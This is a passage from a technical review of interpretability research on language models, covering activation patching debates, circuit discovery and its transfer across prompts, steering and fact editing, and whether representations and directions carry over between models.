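| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the block's direction cannot affect the output by itself, yet most of the patch's effect disappeared without it. Patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. But the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same comparisons, so Makelov and colleagues do not consider subspace patching unsound in general.

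Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the disconnected-part test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the first unit has no effect on the output, and neither do certain mixtures of the second and third units. The third unit's direction therefore has a disconnected part too. Without that part, patching from input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit.

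Wu and colleagues also criticised the measure based on the logit gap. A patch that lowers the model's probability for the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half the gap without changing any answers. Since only 4.2% of answers changed, they regard the feed-forward result as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with this much effect would together change the answer.

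The two groups hardly differ on the facts. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, it reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. Their toy example is a good reason not to rely on the disconnected-part test alone, but it does not explain the null result for the whole block. Makelov and colleagues allow that the block might contain two signals that normally cancel, and that the patch might change only one of them. Even then, the patch puts the block into a state that ordinary sentences do not produce, so its effect is a bad guide to what the block does without intervention.

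### Different explanations that pass the same tests

An intervention is more convincing if only one explanation fits its results. In the exhaustive searches of small networks mentioned earlier, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) found many explanations for the same behaviour. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

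A search that started with circuits found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. Each subset had on average about 536 consistent readings of what its neurons computed, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started with just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both algorithms had perfect matches. Most of these explanations contradict each other about what the network computes or where it does so.

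Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so an explanation has little behaviour to match. Training the same network on more logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that richer behaviour leaves fewer possible explanations. But larger networks also have more parts to combine. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that nobody has shown whether the problem persists in large language models.

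When more than one explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter in practice which one they use, but only for inputs on which the explanations agree.

DAS avoids some of this ambiguity by allowing only rotations, which amounts to assuming that models store variables along straight directions. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, does not require this assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that some map will then align any algorithm perfectly with any network, given five conditions:

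- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room to match the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network and the algorithm solve the same task.

Roughly, a layer that preserves the whole input contains enough information to compute any variable in any algorithm. A flexible enough map can compute the variable itself, then produce activations that lead to the required output. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may therefore reflect what the map computes rather than what the network computes.

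Sutter and colleagues confirmed that such maps can be learned in practice. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. With this network, IIA reached 100% even on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. With rotations, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it roughly tracked that model's ability to do the task. This result favours rotations, but Sutter and colleagues could not turn the intuition into a principled rule, and rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

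Testing the maps on new inputs was more useful. The flexible maps did well on held-out sentences when the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when they had not. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to judging such explanations, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that anyone can learn one that works on unseen inputs.

A misleading result can still generalise, though. The misleading feed-forward direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small also worked on new names and templates. It failed a different test, which compared it with patching the whole block.

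### How far the effects reach

A successful intervention shows that changing a correlate changes the output under the tested conditions. How far this holds under other conditions has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small worked on unfamiliar names and templates. In an earlier study of the chat model Alpaca, Wu and colleagues report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85% on a simple reasoning task, even with inputs outside the training domain.

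Steering has been less dependable. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and others for the gap between reading a concept accurately and steering it reliably. The truth directions of Ying and colleagues and of Jayabahu also worked better for detection than for steering.

An average can hide this unreliability. If a politeness vector makes 70% of replies much politer and 30% slightly ruder, its mean effect is still clearly positive, so the share of prompts on which it has the intended effect is more informative.

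Steering may be hard partly because later layers cancel some of the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, whereas independent directions would give roughly 0. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which is evidence of a direct response and not just a correlation.

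The response to steering also depends on the steering vector's direction. Patrawala and colleagues approximated how the next layer responds to small changes and found two common cases among the directions that a layer writes most strongly. After a push of size α, the next layer adds about −α along some of these directions, which cancels the push, and about 0.5α along others, which brings the total to 1.5α. Two steering vectors of equal strength could therefore have very different effects one layer later.

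This could explain why Anthropic researchers had to amplify some features to as much as ten times their highest observed value before steering worked well. Patrawala and colleagues suggest the connection but did not test it with steering experiments. If they are right, stronger steering may overcome the correction, but it would also put the model into states it never reaches in normal use, where results from ordinary text don't reliably predict its behaviour.

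Edits to a model's stored facts raise the same problem, and they are more permanent. The best-known method, ROME, changes the matrix *W* that converts a feed-forward block's neuron activations *x* into its output. It replaces *W* with W + abᵀ, which adds the vector (b · x)a to the block's output. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the method chooses *a* and *b* so that the block produces an output leading to "Rome" when *x* represents the Eiffel Tower, while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

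Such an edit can succeed on the target sentence and fail elsewhere. Makelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which changing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it. A model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and still give directions to the tower from the Louvre. The formula also suggests how rephrasing the question could make an edit fail. If the new wording halves b · x, the block adds only half the correction.

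An edit can also succeed on the target sentence without showing where the model stored the fact. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They show that many ROME edits closely resemble an intervention along a single direction in the feed-forward block. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all its effect, as in the name task. So an edit can activate a dormant pathway that produces the new answer while leaving the model's usual pathway to the old answer in place.

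They also used DAS to find directions that swap one landmark's city for another's, training a separate direction on each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair only has to produce the other landmark's city, and would probably fail on any other pair. They recommend training on many facts and testing on different ones, so that a success is evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

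## Whether a circuit holds across prompts

Patching and ablation usually test one component or direction at a time. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers combine the results of many such tests into a circuit. The prompts they choose affect which circuit they find, so a circuit may describe little beyond how the model handles those prompts.

### How researchers find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers start with a task that has a clear right answer and a set of prompts for it, often a few hundred. They pair each prompt with a version that lacks the information needed to answer. They treat the model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, where two components are connected if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections.

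To score a connection, researchers patch in its value from the partner prompt and measure how much the model's answer changes. A model with 8 billion parameters has about a million connections, so for large models they usually estimate the scores from gradients, which indicate how small changes would affect the output. They average the scores over all the prompts and keep the highest-ranked connections, for example the top 5%. Another method, ACDC, goes through the connections and removes each one that barely affects the output.

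The last step is to run the circuit with everything else ablated and measure its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here *m* is the average logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and "nothing" is the model with every connection ablated. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 for "nothing" and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 75%. It can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out components that lower *m*, and it is negative if *m* is lower for the circuit than for "nothing".

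### The indirect object circuit

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small performs the name task that Makelov and colleagues later used. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit gap of 3.56.

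Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record, at the second "John", to locate the first |
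| Duplicate-token heads | Locate the first "John" directly from the second |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the name they attend to, "Mary", into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if someone ablates the name movers |

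With the other heads ablated, the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit gap. The ablation replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This average preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to expect a name.

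Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from it and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original gap of 3.56. The circuit is therefore incomplete, even though it is faithful on its own prompts.

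Those prompts came from only 15 templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated "Mary", GPT-2 chose the wrong name 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the explanation does not cover. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. It also cites Franco and others (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small and two other models. The circuits fell into families, and different sentence templates produced different families. A head could keep its overall role across templates while carrying different internal signals, so a head shared by two circuits may not work the same way in both.

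The labels researchers give to heads can be just as narrow. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Earlier researchers had called it a previous-token head because of its role in the name task. On 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

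### Circuits that fail on other variants of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested more systematically whether circuits transfer between prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: choosing the right name, recalling which item is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the word order. They searched for a separate circuit on each variant in GPT-2 Small, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving out tasks a model could not do.

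They compared the circuits' connections using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 46, they contain 154 distinct connections in total. Their similarity is therefore 46/154, or about 0.30, even though nearly half of each circuit's connections are also in the other.

Average overlaps between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what had changed. A perfect overlap would score 1, but even circuits found on two halves of the same set of prompts overlapped by only 0.58. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the connections, would overlap by 0.026.

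Rai and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other variants, because overlap does not show whether a circuit works on other prompts. They counted a circuit as failing on a variant only if it was less faithful than the circuit found on that variant, by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
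| Choosing a name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Items in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The clearest failures came from prompts that list eight items in eight boxes and then ask what one box contains. In the Qwen model, the circuit found on questions about the third item had a faithfulness of 108% on those questions but 39% on questions about the eighth item, where the eighth item's own circuit scored 93%. The shortfall was much smaller in the opposite direction, with the eighth item's circuit scoring 96% on questions about the third.

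In GPT-2 Small, circuits for the indirect object task failed to transfer between prompts with names and prompts that used "Person X" and "Person Y" instead. The circuit for names scored 56% on the letters, compared with 83% for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 60% on the names, compared with 73% for the names' own circuit.

A circuit can score high faithfulness on a varied set of prompts and still combine separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition and box prompts in equal numbers. In the Llama model, the addition circuit scored 92% on addition and −17% on boxes, while the box circuit scored 60% on boxes and 12% on addition. A single circuit from the mixed prompts scored 92% on addition and 70% on boxes. All but 2% of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was largely the two circuits combined.

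To address this, they sort the prompts into groups by the pattern of connection scores each one produces, before looking for circuits. On the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants. On the other pairs, the resulting circuits did not consistently differ more than circuits from random groups, so the method is better at finding large differences than subtle ones.

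### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a study that varied the prompts much less. In its main task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more, and then the first five again, and the model should predict the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a control mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

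To test whether the differences between the circuits matter, they started with the common core, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added the connections that appear only in one band's circuit and measured the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on that band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 73.3 percentage points on the other conditions and 75.6 on the band itself, so the transfer efficiency was 97%.

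| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy restored by common core alone | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band, so most of the variation between circuits came from rerunning the method on a fresh sample of words. A circuit from one run was still about as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own.

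The common core of the largest model restores only 14% of the circuit's accuracy, while connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions restore 99% or more in every model above 70 million parameters. The low figure for the core could suggest that the bands use different mechanisms, but redundancy would also produce this pattern. Suppose a model has two interchangeable connections for one step, and discovery keeps one of them at random. All five circuits contain the same one in only 1 of 16 cases, so the core usually lacks that step, but one of the two always appears in at least three circuits.

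The reported gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, but the researchers report elsewhere that single-band connections close almost none of that gap. The added set therefore seems to include connections that several bands share, which makes its good transfer less surprising. The average transfer figure also obscures poor transfer in one direction. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger.

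Other tests support the claim that the bands share a mechanism. Swapping the models' activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band, and this test does not depend on the circuits. The researchers also trained small networks on a task with two separate routes to an answer, one copying from the prompt and the other recalling a memorised table. The circuits for these two routes overlapped by only 0.21, and transfer efficiency was about −6%, so the method can detect separate mechanisms. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% across word frequencies.

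The study also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look more complete than they are. Researchers who list the heads in a circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, generally keep all of those heads' connections to later components. In this study, keeping all the outgoing connections of the common core's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the core's accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points.

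### How both findings can be right

The two studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule, but asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the third may involve a different way of finding the answer. Rai and colleagues cite separate evidence for this from the box task, where 2025 work found three interacting mechanisms rather than a single circuit.

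They also agree that the overlap between circuits is a poor guide to their function. In the Llama model, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for two-number sums and another for three-number sums. The two overlapped by only 0.36, yet each scored 93% on the two-number sums and 90% on the three-number sums. Across all their pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

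The disagreement is partly about how large a difference has to be to count. A shortfall of 5.9 percentage points was enough for one of the seven two-way failures. That study's margin of error accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the instability of circuit discovery, which was the main source of variation in the Pythia circuits. In GPT-2 Small, one circuit was found on sentences that mention the giver first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It was tested on six other sets of prompts for the name task, and on four of them it beat the circuit found on that set. Some apparent failures to transfer may therefore mean only that discovery found a better circuit on one set of prompts than on another.

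This weakens the evidence from the 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred. The seven pairs in which neither transferred are stronger evidence, because one circuit being better overall would not explain why both failed. In four of the seven, both shortfalls exceeded 10 points. So a change of wording or position can lead a model to use a different mechanism, but two circuits with different connections may also be samples of the same mechanism.

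### Models made of narrow rules

When a circuit fails on new prompts, the method may have missed part of a general mechanism, or the model may not have one. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the second possibility in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps.

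A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward blocks had a faithfulness of 96%. The heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the later feed-forward blocks produce the answer there. Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. Many of them respond to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. For instance, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180.

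Together, such rules can give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers ending in 8, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 is boosted by all three, although no single neuron does the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a memorised table of sums.

The researchers sorted the neurons into types of rule and classified 91% of the 3,200 most important ones for each operation. The classification is fairly loose, since a neuron qualified if the prompts that activated it most matched a rule's prompts by more than 60%, and people had chosen the rules after looking at the patterns. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other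 sums fell by less. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a given sum brought accuracy close to zero. This was already true when the model first became good at arithmetic during training, so the rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

Other researchers have found similar collections of mechanisms in other tasks. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello uses many separate heuristics. Rai and colleagues cite work in which a model recalls a fact by adding together the contributions of several independent mechanisms. They also cite their own earlier finding that sound and faulty mechanisms compete when a model closes brackets in computer code.

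If a model works this way, a faithful explanation has to be a long list. The arithmetic account already needs 3,200 neurons for each of four operations, mostly on numbers below 1,000, and about 45% of the neurons important to an operation matter only for that operation. A shorter account would be easier to understand but would describe an algorithm the model doesn't use. The findings would then be narrow because of how the model works, not because the method is flawed.

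Some mechanisms are more general. In the Pythia models, at least 85% of the heads in the standard copying mechanism belonged to the core shared by all word frequencies. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, also learn a general algorithm. The arithmetic result for the four language models may also depend on how they split up numbers. All four treat a number such as 226 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

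Comparing a circuit's failures with the model's can help show whether the explanation or the model is narrow. The Qwen model answered at least 96% of the box questions correctly at each of the three positions for which Rai and colleagues report its accuracy. When the circuit for the third item fails on the eighth, the model is still using something that the circuit lacks. If the model itself fails where its known rules are weak, the limitation is probably the model's own. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this in 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right and 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more applicable rule neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. The list of rules therefore explains well how the model reaches correct answers, but only weakly indicates which sums it will get wrong.

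## Which findings carry over to other models

A circuit that works on every prompt in one model may still be absent from another. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, so this should be rare. In a 2020 essay that Trott quotes, Olah and others wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in every model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year. Most of the evidence since then fits a middle case that the essay also described, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others afresh.

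### What counts as the same mechanism

Biologists have a similar problem. No two brains have the same wiring, yet researchers identify the same types of cell in different animals by their gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott adapted this approach to language models. Each of the five kinds of correspondence listed earlier supports a different claim about a second model:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
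|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do X |
| Position | Those heads sit about halfway through the layers in both |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in both |
| Relations | They come in the layer just after heads that do Y |
| Configuration | Their parameters occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott considers a match in function the only strict requirement for a finding to carry over to another model, because different systems can do the same job in different ways. But a researcher who knows only that the function matches still doesn't know where in the new model to look, or when in training to start looking.

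Trott's experiment on previous-token heads tested development and position. For a text of *n* tokens, the score of head *h* is

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token *j* while processing token *i*. A head with a score of 0.9 gives 90% of its attention, on average, to the token just before. Trott scored every head on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. The models were nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints in training.

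In all four sizes, the highest score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, when the models had read about 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models using only the training step explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and went higher.

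The agreement is a little less precise than these figures suggest. Every trajectory rises once from low to high, and any two curves of that shape will correlate fairly well. Most of the checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so the timing is coarse after that. Still, a researcher could have used the smallest model alone to predict roughly when these heads would appear in the largest.

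The heads' positions agreed much less. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott compared each head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current token, but the developmental results did not.

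*Start Making Sense(s)* shows that findings about what attention heads do can change with model size. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective determines whether the lamb is food or an animal. Two heads in the smallest Pythia model attend from the noun to the adjective. When the researchers wrote "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two attended to "of" instead. When a verb determined the meaning, as in "polished the case", the heads that attended to it were almost entirely different. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads attended to the word that determined the meaning in all of these cases.

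The causal effect, by contrast, was weaker in the larger model. The small model's vectors explained about 15% of the variation in people's judgements of word meaning. Ablating its two heads lowered this by 3 percentage points more, on average over training, than ablating other heads in the same layer. The larger model's vectors explained 52%, and ablating its six most consistent heads lowered this by 0.1 points more than ablating control heads, with no measurable difference in the layer that performed best. The finding of narrow heads with a clear causal role therefore did not carry over to the larger model, where the heads were broader and their individual roles were hard to detect.

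### Induction heads and other recurring parts

Induction heads are the best candidate for a universal mechanism. They rely on a previous-token head, which records in the residual stream, at each token, which token came before it. An attention head computes a query vector *qᵢ* for the token it is processing and a key vector *kⱼ* for that token and each one before it. The larger the product *qᵢ* · *kⱼ*, the more attention the head gives to token *j*. If a text contains "Marlow ferry" and later "Marlow" again, the induction head's query at the second "Marlow" matches the key at "ferry", because that key carries the record that "Marlow" came before. The head therefore attends to "ferry" and raises the score of "ferry" as the next token.

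The induction head finds a match using the previous-token head's record of which token came before each position, so the previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer. The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on made-up names.

Trott cites evidence that induction heads correspond across models on four of the five axes. Heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, develop at similar times, work with previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Some also match tokens that are similar rather than identical, which could connect them to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how directly induction heads contribute to this ability.

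The evidence extends beyond Pythia. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) summarises companion studies of three models with different training pipelines. Previous-token and induction circuits formed in all three within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But different heads performed induction across six seeds of a much smaller model. So the finding that these circuits form early carries over to other models, but the specific heads have to be identified again in each one.

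Other circuits also develop similarly across models. Trott describes a 2024 study by Tigges and others that followed several circuits, including one for subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models. The circuits developed in broadly the same order and at similar times across model sizes. Another 2024 study found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) cites research that found some individual neurons recurring across separate training runs of GPT-2. That doesn't establish that most neurons recur, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds can produce very different dictionaries.

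### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and others proposed the broadest version of universality, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their architecture and even if some learn from text and others from images. A representation here is the set of activation vectors a model produces for a collection of inputs. Each model has its own coordinates, so researchers compare the relations among its vectors instead of comparing vectors directly across models. If a language model's vectors for captions about dogs and wolves are close together, a vision model's vectors for the matching photographs should be too.

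*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the original test with 1,024 image-text pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models. It found two reasons why larger models would look more alike even if they were unrelated.

Greater width and depth can both raise similarity scores between models, even when the models are unrelated. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the full pattern of similarities among the inputs. For two unrelated sets of vectors with *d* coordinates and *n* inputs, its score grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, so wider models start from a higher baseline. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs that could match by chance, and deeper models give more.

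Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that texts no longer matched their images, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. If *s* is the real score and τ is the 95th percentile of the scores, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if this is negative. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, and Gröger and colleagues saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. Another measure calculates what share of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. About 1% would match by chance. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

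*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance after correction, and scores were generally higher for larger models.

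They then required the models to agree on distances as well. Each shared link counted in full only if its relative length was the same in both models, and otherwise received the weight

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/τ)

where *D₁* and *D₂* are the two lengths and this τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and practically zero when τ is 0.01. The global score kept 83% of its value at the first tolerance, 35% at the second and 5.5% at the third, and the local score fell almost in parallel. Scores have to fall when the requirement gets stricter. The better evidence is that the advantage of larger models also shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on what is related to what, but much less on how closely.

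This supports a weaker hypothesis than the original one, and it doesn't show whether the models compute anything in the same way. Two networks could both represent dogs as similar to wolves but compute those representations quite differently. The tests also compare language models with vision models, not with other language models.

### Moving directions between models

A more practical test of similarity is to take a probe, feature or steering vector from one model and use it in another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran pairs of models on the same text and learned a map from one residual stream to the other:

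h_B ≈ P h_A + b

Here *h_A* and *h_B* are the two models' activations at chosen layers, *P* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. Each pair consisted of two sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma 2, so both models were trained on the same kind of data.

A linear map between two models' activations can be tested by running the first part of one model, translating its activations and finishing the computation in the other. Starting in GPT-2 Small and finishing in GPT-2 Medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07 and worse than the medium model's 2.77. Going from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion one gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). The maps therefore preserve a lot, but they don't supply what the larger model adds.

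Results for particular directions were mixed. Probes trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and then translated to the 160-million-parameter model did about as well as probes trained directly on the larger model. When Chen and colleagues transferred an SAE from the smaller Gemma model to the larger, the share of variance it failed to explain doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Starting from a transferred SAE still saved computation. In Pythia, training one further to high quality took 30% to 50% less computation than training a new one. Vectors that make Gemma reply in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors also transferred successfully in most cases between sizes of Llama 3 and between sizes of GPT-2.

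Models from different developers are a harder test. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared models from five families using 300 fixed prompts. They described each direction by its cosine similarity to the model's activations on each prompt, which gives 300 numbers however many coordinates the model's residual stream has. To transfer a direction to a new model, they averaged these numbers across several models and used the averages as weights in a sum of the new model's activations on the same prompts.

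The study covered ten properties, such as refusal, sentiment and toxicity. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the lists for the same property had an average similarity of 0.79. Gemma's similarity to the other four was only 0.19, and some of its directions pointed the opposite way. When each of the four was treated in turn as the new model, transferred detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.95. On Gemma, the detectors scored 0.97 for mathematics but 0.59 for emotion and 0.56 for scientific reasoning. Transferred steering raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points.

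Some of this agreement may come from the datasets. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a direction that separates them could represent writing style rather than toxicity. For toxicity, mathematics and factual questions, the positive and negative examples came from different datasets, and all three concepts scored 1.00 on the four similar families. Sentiment and emotion each used a single dataset and scored 0.88 and 0.77, though sycophancy also used a single dataset and scored 1.00. Kim and Han also chose the layer in each model where the families' directions agreed best. That choice favours agreement, and it seems to require labelled examples from the model being treated as new.

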